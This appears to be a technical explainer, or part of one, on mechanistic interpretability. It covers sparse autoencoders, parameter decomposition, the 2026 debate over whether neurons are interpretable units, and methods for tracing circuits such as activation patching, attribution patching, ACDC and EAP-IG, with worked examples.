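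Dictionaries also differ when researchers retrain them from a different random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features matched. The overlap was greater for dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty than for newer designs that keep a fixed number of features active. Anthropic had earlier reported that features were largely universal across models, but it compared one-layer transformers. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

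Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that common measures, including automated description scores, often failed to distinguish these transformers from trained ones. This may be because text already contains plenty of structure and a random network preserves much of it. For instance, a feature can fire on a particular word without the model having learned anything. The researchers did find features in trained models that clearly came from learned computation, so a dictionary can capture what a model learned, but a high average score is poor evidence that it has.

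In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, fitted to labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on types of request missing from its training data. No single autoencoder feature was enough to detect harmful intent. A combination of about twenty features fit the training examples but did clearly worse than the probe on new types of request. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* likewise describes a field in which different teams' feature maps disagreed and practical uses generally failed to beat simpler methods.

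Defenders reply that the comparison favours probes, because a probe requires someone to name the concept in advance and label examples of it, while a dictionary can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this distinction, recommending sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. I expect a good unit of explanation to help with both, but a dictionary can still suggest hypotheses even if it detects known concepts poorly.

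Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, are a technical remedy that reduces absorption but doesn't remove it. The first part of the dictionary has to rebuild the activations on its own, and so does each larger part that contains it. A general feature in the first part therefore can't stay inactive on "short" while a specialised feature in a later part represents the word. Learned features remain in wide use. The catalogue Neuronpedia lists Google DeepMind's later collection Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope, alongside transcoders, which learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes.

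### Splitting the weights

Neurons and learned features are both values that a network computes as it runs. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights that produce those values. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes three requirements for the pieces: they must add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

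The first requirement is not enough to determine the pieces. Take a layer that doubles its first input, a, and triples its second, b, so that its output is (2a, 3b). One way to split it is into a piece that doubles a and a piece that triples b. Another is into these two:

piece 1: ½(a + b) × (2, 3)

piece 2: ½(a − b) × (2, −3)

They also add up to (2a, 3b). But suppose a and b are never both nonzero in the training data. Then the first split needs one piece on each input, while the second always needs two. If we require that few pieces be necessary, we therefore choose the first split, using information about the data that the weights alone don't contain.

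The original method estimates from gradients which pieces matter on an input, runs the network with only those, and adjusts the pieces to reduce the change in output. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including one with superposition, but it was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed this in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction, and trained a small function to predict the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1, on a given input. During training they multiply the piece by

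m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 can take any strength between nothing and full, and the output should hardly change whichever it takes. This is a stricter test than switching the piece off once, because it also catches pieces that happen to cancel each other.

Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, and found pieces of GPT-2 Small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball. The method is attractive because its pieces together make up the whole network, so there is no unexplained remainder of the kind a sparse autoencoder leaves. But the pieces still need descriptions, and these tests used far smaller models than those that already have sparse autoencoders.

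### The return of the neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's neuron-description project, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

He begins with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples are more informative than the fact that cats and cars have something in common, since almost any two things do. The new description covers things that "cats and cars" leaves out, and it excludes many others. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a 30 October revision clarifying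 that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature spread into neurons for dogs, apparently to save space. Cammarata points out that superposition requires later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, and says that none do. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

His main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after he added architectural improvements developed since the original, without changing the model's size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for different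 kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller versions to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

An earlier change to the architecture, Anthropic's SoLU, replaced the usual nonlinear function and increased the share of neurons that were easy to interpret to about 60%. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, it may have done so by making other features even harder to find. A network with readable neurons may therefore still contain features that nobody has found.

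### What "90%" counts

Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In models such as Qwen3, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, z₁ and z₂, and multiplies them after passing the first through a nonlinear function:

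a = SiLU(z₁) × z₂, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When z₁ is 3, the neuron's activation is about 5.7 if z₂ is 2 and about −5.7 if z₂ is −2. The neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative, so the two signs can have quite different effects. A neuron with one role at each pole, positive and negative, may therefore have two roles in total. If 90% of poles have one role and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one role at each pole.

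Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated. The blog thezvi quotes another of his examples, a neuron that fired on "pr", on web addresses encoded in base64, and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

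It is hard to decide when a neuron's response to something related counts as a second function. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he treats as related. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

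The essay contrasts its estimate with the 1.7% of neurons classed as interpretable in OpenAI's 2023 project. thezvi notes that the two figures are not comparable because they come from different models and tests. A fairer comparison uses the 2023 project's model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The sampling error is about plus or minus four percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what counts as having one main meaning.

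### Testing neurons on a larger model

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Its MLP layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Their first experiment zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that rise would lower the probability the model typically gives to the correct token by about 6%. This is a modest drop for removing so many activations, although an average over ordinary text could hide a severe effect on something rare.

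They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Two inputs that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network handles them the same way. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

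Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model told activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** Where the neuron fires strongly, the researchers replaced its activations with simulated ones. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
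- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because it measures whether the description preserves what the neuron does for the model. Detection against random text is easier, because an overly broad description can still score well. Input synthesis shows that something fitting the description activates the neuron, but other things may activate it too.

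Another control is to compare neurons with random directions, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions in BERT as often as in its neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes, but not in their headline figures. The 95% is relative to random text and the 73% is relative to the best possible repair, so neither figure alone shows that neurons are better units than random directions.

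### Replies and independent evidence

The paper's sparsity result came from one model, and a reply of 28 November tested whether it holds more widely. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number rose in every family of dense models, which have no experts:

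| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, but it makes the claim less useful. Even with a perfect description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, a nearly complete account of a single token would have to include 286,000 neurons.

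The reply also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out one expert that is active on every token and that the experiment never ablated. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Inneratom-ai has not tested whether this also happens in Goodfire's model.

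Research outside Goodfire also supports using neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This removes one of the main reasons for training a second model, at least for tracing circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), research for the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what neurons add to the output. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. By this measure, a neuron can have a single, consistent effect even when the inputs that activate it look unrelated. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

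According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers might understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Accurate descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal this, because the dangerous meaning belongs to the combination. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted interpretability to find unexpected and harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. Tests on ordinary text are weak evidence about those situations.

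Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells ways of understanding and modifying models. SV Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion. But that interest depends more on networks being understandable than on which unit is used to understand them. Goodfire's own *Understanding and steering Llama 3* had called sparse autoencoders the most successful approach so far. Inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90% estimate, which so far rests on Goodfire's own preliminary audits.

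## How is a node's activation traced to earlier nodes?

Researchers trace the activation of a neuron or feature to earlier nodes to explain how the network computed it. A description of what activates the neuron or feature doesn't explain this. Part of the tracing is exact arithmetic, because a transformer builds its residual stream by addition. For the rest, researchers have to change nodes in a running network and observe the effects, or estimate the effects when there are too many nodes to change one by one.

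### Splitting a sum into its parts

A node that reads the residual stream multiplies it by a vector of weights, w, so its input splits into one term for the embedding and one for each earlier node:

w · stream = w · embedding + w · (output of node 1) + w · (output of node 2) + …

If a neuron's input is 5, the terms might be 1 from the embedding, 4.5 from an attention head and −0.5 from an earlier neuron.

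Direct logit attribution applies the same split to the logits. Researchers usually apply it to the difference between two logits. A much-studied example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Let u be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Then

contribution of node i = u · (output of node i)

A head with a contribution of 2 raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 relative to that of "John". Taking the difference cancels out the effect of nodes that only make names in general more likely.

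Layer normalisation complicates this. It subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, both before a layer reads the stream and before the unembedding. The standard deviation depends on every node's output. A simpler version, which divides a stream of two numbers by its vector length, shows the problem. If one node writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), the stream is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so a later node that reads only the first number gets 3/5, or 0.6. Without the second node, the length would be 3 and the later node would get 1, even though the second node writes 0 to the first entry. Researchers can hold the divisor at its value from the actual run. The contributions then add up correctly, but they don't predict what would happen if a node were missing.

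Nonlinear functions cause a similar difficulty, because the split applies to a neuron's input and not to its activation. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one node and −2 from another, so its activation is 1. Removing the first node lowers the activation by 1, but would lower it by 3 if the second node were already gone. So there is no single correct answer to how much of the activation the first node produced.

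Direct logit attribution also leaves out any effect a node has through later nodes. A head's output may matter only because a later head uses it as input, in which case the earlier head's direct contribution to the logits can be zero.

### Removing a node

Ablation measures a node's importance by replacing its activation during a run and recording how the output changes. The simplest replacement is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the node's average over a dataset slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning. If a node's activation is always between 9 and 11, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, and the resulting change in output is poor evidence of what the variation between 9 and 11 does.

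An influential 2022 study of factual recall instead added random noise to the prompt's embeddings and looked for activations that restored the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the study used, the model can still complete the sentence correctly, so there is nothing to restore. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) note that researchers have not agreed on which replacement is best.

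All these replacements can disrupt several kinds of information at once. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that a location should follow. Ablating a node disrupts whichever of these it carries, and the drop in performance doesn't show which were disrupted.

### Copying activations between runs

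Activation patching replaces a node's activation with its value on a second, carefully chosen prompt. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and save every activation.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in one important detail, and save those activations too.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite one node's activation with its saved value from the other run. Compute everything after that node afresh.
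4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the other prompt.

The corrupted prompt could be the clean prompt about John and Mary with its ending changed to "Mary gave the bag to", which makes "John" the right answer. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the difference to 0, the copying has restored half of the gap of 6.

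The choice of corrupted prompt determines which nodes can show an effect. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates nodes that distinguish the landmarks, while comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation locates nodes that respond to the language. If a node has the same activation on both prompts, copying that activation from one run to the other changes nothing. Comparing landmarks therefore can't reveal a node that signals that a place name should come next, however important that node is.

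In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) applied the method to GPT-2 Small by copying the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. In early layers, the clean answer returned only when he copied the stream at the third name, which differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the position that restored the answer shifted to the end of the prompt, so the information must have moved there from the third name in those layers. He points out that this shows where the information about the repeated name is, but not what the model computes from it. The model could detect the repetition before moving the information, or move the name first and then compare it with the others.

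Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because contributions add up in logits. Probabilities can distort an effect, since adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't change when a node closes most of the gap but leaves the wrong answer slightly ahead. The logit difference can also mislead, because the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit on the corrupted prompt. A patch that simply damages the model can lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

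### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

A researcher can copy clean activations into the corrupted run and see what restores the behaviour, or copy corrupted activations into the clean run and see what breaks it. Restoring tests whether a node is sufficient, and breaking tests whether it is necessary. The two often disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a node C that depends on two earlier nodes, A and B:

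| How C depends on A and B | Restore A alone | Break A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | No effect | Behaviour lost |
| C needs either | Behaviour restored | No effect |

Another example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, the breaking experiment finds the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings. Restoring one node at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier steps. Restoring a late node can therefore bring back the behaviour without showing how the network produced it.

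Some nodes in real models behave like the second row of the table. In the circuit for the John and Mary task, ablating a head that copies the right name causes a backup head in a later layer to copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 10 to the logit difference would lower it by only 3, so the head would appear to add only 3. Nanda suspects that GPT-2 has these backups partly because its training randomly switched off some attention connections, which would favour having backups. He says newer models, which are mostly trained without this, reportedly still have some redundancy.

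Some heads consistently push the model's output away from the right answer, so disabling them improves performance. A researcher who found only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones could therefore report that this partial circuit fully reproduces the model's performance.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a node affects every later node that takes input from it, so patching measures the node's total effect. Path patching changes only what a single later node receives. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, credits path patching to two 2023 papers, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

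Suppose node A has an activation of 1, node B doubles it, and node C adds A and B together:

B = 2A, C = A + B

On the clean prompt, C is 3. A is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and patching that value into the clean run the ordinary way lowers C to 0. To isolate the direct path from A to C, we subtract A's clean output from C's input, add its corrupted output, and keep B at its clean value of 2. C falls only to 2, so the direct effect is 1. The other 2 units of the total effect pass through B.

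In a transformer this substitution is easy because each node's input is a sum. Path patching can distinguish between arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. If patching node A and patching node B both change the output, A may affect the output only through B, or A may act on the output directly while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens A's effect. Only the second arrangement has a direct path from A to the output.

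The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of nodes. GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes, counting its 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers, the token input and the logits. Almost every node can take input from every earlier one, and each head has three separate inputs, so there are about 32,000 connections to test.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If M is the logit difference, a is a node's activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ is its value in the other run, then

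effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The formula assumes that the gradient, ∂M/∂a, is constant from a to a′. Setting a′ to zero and reversing the sign gives the activation-times-gradient rule in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

Attribution patching needs two forward passes to get both sets of activations, and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all nodes at once. Activation patching needs a new forward pass for each node. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster.

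He compared the two methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for attention heads and for the outputs of most layers, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, which seems to act as an extension of the embedding. Patches to these two were the largest changes he tried, and a straight-line estimate works best when the patch is a small part of the stream.

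It also fails when a node is saturated, meaning a small change has almost no effect but a large one would. For example, an attention weight close to zero barely responds to a small change, although the patch might push it close to one. The estimate would then be near zero even if the patch has a large effect. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms. Researchers can check the highest-ranked nodes with activation patching, but they have no reason to check nodes that were ranked low.

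Integrated gradients reduces this problem by measuring the gradient at several points between the two values:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · (average of ∂M/∂a at m points between a and a′)

The estimate for a single node approaches the true effect as the number of points increases, provided everything else in the run stays fixed. Each point requires another forward and backward pass.

### A worked example

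A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

Let x₁ be 1, and compare a run in which x₂ is 2 with one in which it is 0:

| | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| y | 6 | 1 |

Setting x₂ to 0 lowers y from 6 to 1, so the true effect is 5.

The gradient estimate uses the slope of y at x₂ = 2. There, h₁ rises by 1 for each unit of x₂ and h₂ is off, so y rises by 2. Lowering x₂ by 2 should therefore lower y by 4. This estimate is 1 too small because it leaves out h₂, which switches on when x₂ falls below 1 and also lowers y.

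Integrated gradients accounts for this by averaging the gradient as x₂ falls from 2 to 0. The gradient is 2 between 2 and 1, and 3 between 1 and 0, where both neurons are active. The average is 2.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct value, 5.

If we had started from the second run, the gradient estimate would have been too large instead of too small. The gradient is 3 where x₂ is 0, so the estimated rise in y from raising x₂ to 2 is 6, but the actual rise is 5. Anyone reporting such a score needs to say which run the gradient came from.

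We can also patch the hidden neurons. Changing h₁ from 3 to 1 lowers y by 4, and changing h₂ from 0 to 1 lowers it by 1. The gradient estimates for both are exact because y is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. This fits Nanda's observation that attribution patching works best near the end of a model, where fewer nonlinear steps remain. Zero ablation would have missed h₂, which accounts for a fifth of the effect of x₂, because its activation in the first run is already 0.

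The credit given by integrated gradients also depends on which run is used for comparison. If both inputs rise together from 0 to their values of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, h₂ never switches on, and the method credits 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. These add up to y's full rise from 0 to 6. The credit for x₂ is 4 here and 5 above because the two calculations compare the same run with different runs.

### Correcting the estimates

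The straight-line estimate can be improved by taking into account how the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change a′ − a, g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, which contains the rates at which the gradient changes. If M were a², raising a from 1 to 2 would raise M by 3. The gradient estimate is 2 and the second term adds 1, so the sum is exact. The correction would not help in the ReLU example, where the gradient is constant on either side of the switch, so the second term is zero. The correction requires a smooth nonlinear function such as SiLU.

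Earlier fixes used only the curvature of the nonlinear function at the patched node. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response, and that using it as a correction produced errors above 750%. Most of the error comes from how later layers process the changed activation.

The correction was tested on 14 combinations of model and task. For each combination, the error was averaged over the five nodes with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. Another version of the correction splits the change into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

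| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the exception, Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that the correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Errors on factual recall remained high everywhere, between 32% and 64% even after five steps.

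This can change a ranking noticeably. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect on the John and Mary task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

It is less clear whether the one-step correction saves computation. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the correction, while patching a head exactly takes a single forward pass. They suggest using a reliability score to identify doubtful heads and correcting only those. But the score is the size of the correction divided by the original estimate, so computing the score requires computing the correction first.

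In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tried spending the same effort on exact measurements. They noticed that the errors in the estimates for many nodes have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small, varied sample of nodes exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all the nodes it didn't measure. If the errors in a sample of three were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, every other estimate would rise by 0.3. Guided-AP spends the remaining effort on exact patches of the nodes with the largest estimates.

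For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error across three tasks by 17% to 26% compared with a method that took the same time but used all of it on the largest estimates. A careful researcher would otherwise use that method.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. In two Qwen models, measuring attention heads on some prompts and using the results to correct their average effects on other prompts cut the error for factual completion by 75% to 79%. The group projects that this would save more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts. These results cover only nodes patched one at a time, and the group cautions that accurate scores for single nodes don't guarantee that the highest-scoring nodes work together as a circuit.

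### From scores to a circuit

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a circuit by starting with the whole graph and testing one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's value with the value from the corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Otherwise it restores the original value. It then tests the next connection in the network that remains. The connections left at the end form the circuit, which is smaller when the threshold is higher.

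ACDC measures real effects instead of estimating them, but it needs a forward pass for every connection it tests. The result also depends on which connections it cuts first, because cutting one of two interchangeable connections makes the other necessary. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The 75 circuits differed, even between repeated runs on the same kind of token, but connections found for only one kind of token generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A single run therefore finds one of several sets of connections that can perform the task.

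Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the search with a ranking. Because the input of node v is a sum, changing what node u contributes changes v's input by the same amount, so

score of the connection from u to v = (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where u and u′ are the node's outputs on the two prompts. One set of gradients scores every connection in the model, and researchers keep the ones with the largest scores. EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over m points between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer 13 search methods in one software library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. Another version, EAP-GP, lets the model's own gradients determine the path between the prompts, which helps where the straight line crosses a saturated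 region. It costs roughly twice as much.

Learned masks use training to select which nodes or connections to keep. Each node or connection gets a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its signal passes. The loss has one term for preserving the behaviour and another that pushes the numbers towards zero. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, so this method can identify connections that matter only in combination, which ranking them by separate scores can't. Researchers have to train a new mask for each behaviour.

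The methods need very different numbers of model runs:

| Method | What it measures | Runs for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | True effect of each node | 2 forward, plus 1 per node |
| ACDC | True effect of each connection in the remaining graph | About 1 forward per connection tested |
| Attribution patching, EAP | Estimated effects, all at once | 2 forward, 1 backward |
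| EAP-IG | Estimated effects, averaged over m points | 2 forward, plus m forward and m backward |
| Learned masks | Best combination under the loss | A full training run; 1,000 passes through the data by default for IBCircuit, the version in Seth and colleagues' library |

### Learning how to search

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to train a general search procedure with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The program, called a policy, takes a graph of GPT-2 Small's connections as input. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections at a time, cut all the connections leaving one node, or stop. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if the circuit's output differs too much from the full model's.

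Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours, in three families of four, and tested it on seven others. The full graph was too large for the policy to handle, so he first used EAP-IG to cut the number of connections from 32,000 to 3,000. For each new behaviour, he tested both the original policy and a version trained for 80 more rounds on that behaviour.

The next table shows the number of connections in each method's circuit, with the number of forward passes in brackets. The target was a faithfulness of at least 0.9, on a scale where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's predictions exactly and 0 means it does no better than a model with every connection cut. EAP-IG has no passes listed because, once its scores had been computed, choosing connections required none.

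| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| John and Mary task | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Target missed with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Naming a capital city | Target missed; 0.72 with 113 (5,171) | Target missed with 3,000 | Target just missed; 0.89 with 650 (2,364) |

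ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. EAP-IG did well when a few connections produced most of the behaviour and badly when the computation was spread across more of them. When connections were scored by their effect on the whole output distribution instead of on the logit difference, EAP-IG still failed, but on a different set of behaviours.

Khadka says that some methods use less computation than the policy and some find smaller circuits. The extra training for a new behaviour took about 40,000 forward passes, more than ACDC used for any behaviour, and the original training took about 600,000. Without the extra training, the policy uses roughly 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC's average, so it would have to search for about a hundred circuits to save as many passes as its original training used. Those circuits would also be larger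 and often less faithful.

The policy learned something it could reuse. Policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours, for more than twice as many rounds, ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. The original policy also did more than copy the ranking it had received. Between 30% and 50% of the connections it kept would not have been included in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and removing them reduced faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. This suggests that gradient scores undervalue connections that matter. Khadka tested only one small model and left out a well-known copying behaviour because it would have needed about 16,000 candidate connections.

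### Searching without corrupted prompts

Writing good pairs of prompts takes work, and the resulting circuit can depend on how they are written. Some methods use only clean prompts. One is IBCircuit, a kind of learned mask. Another is contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the network.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Spectral Circuit Analysis, which takes 100 examples of a task, writes each in five ways, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It averages each example's gradients over the five versions to reduce the influence of the wording. For the heads or the MLP weights in each layer, singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the variation among the 100 averaged gradients. The method keeps enough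 directions to cover 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and the gradients in its layer consistently point the same way.

Across 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the method's rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, the top ten heads from both this method and EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit that people had found by hand. Ranking heads by just the size of the same gradients did little better than a random order, so the method seems to work because of the decomposition.

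The method still requires some contrasts. Its loss compares a right answer with a wrong one, so a researcher has to choose the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also used pairs of clean and corrupted prompts to evaluate the rankings, but not to produce them. Producing rankings without such pairs matters most for tasks where there is no natural way to corrupt the prompt.
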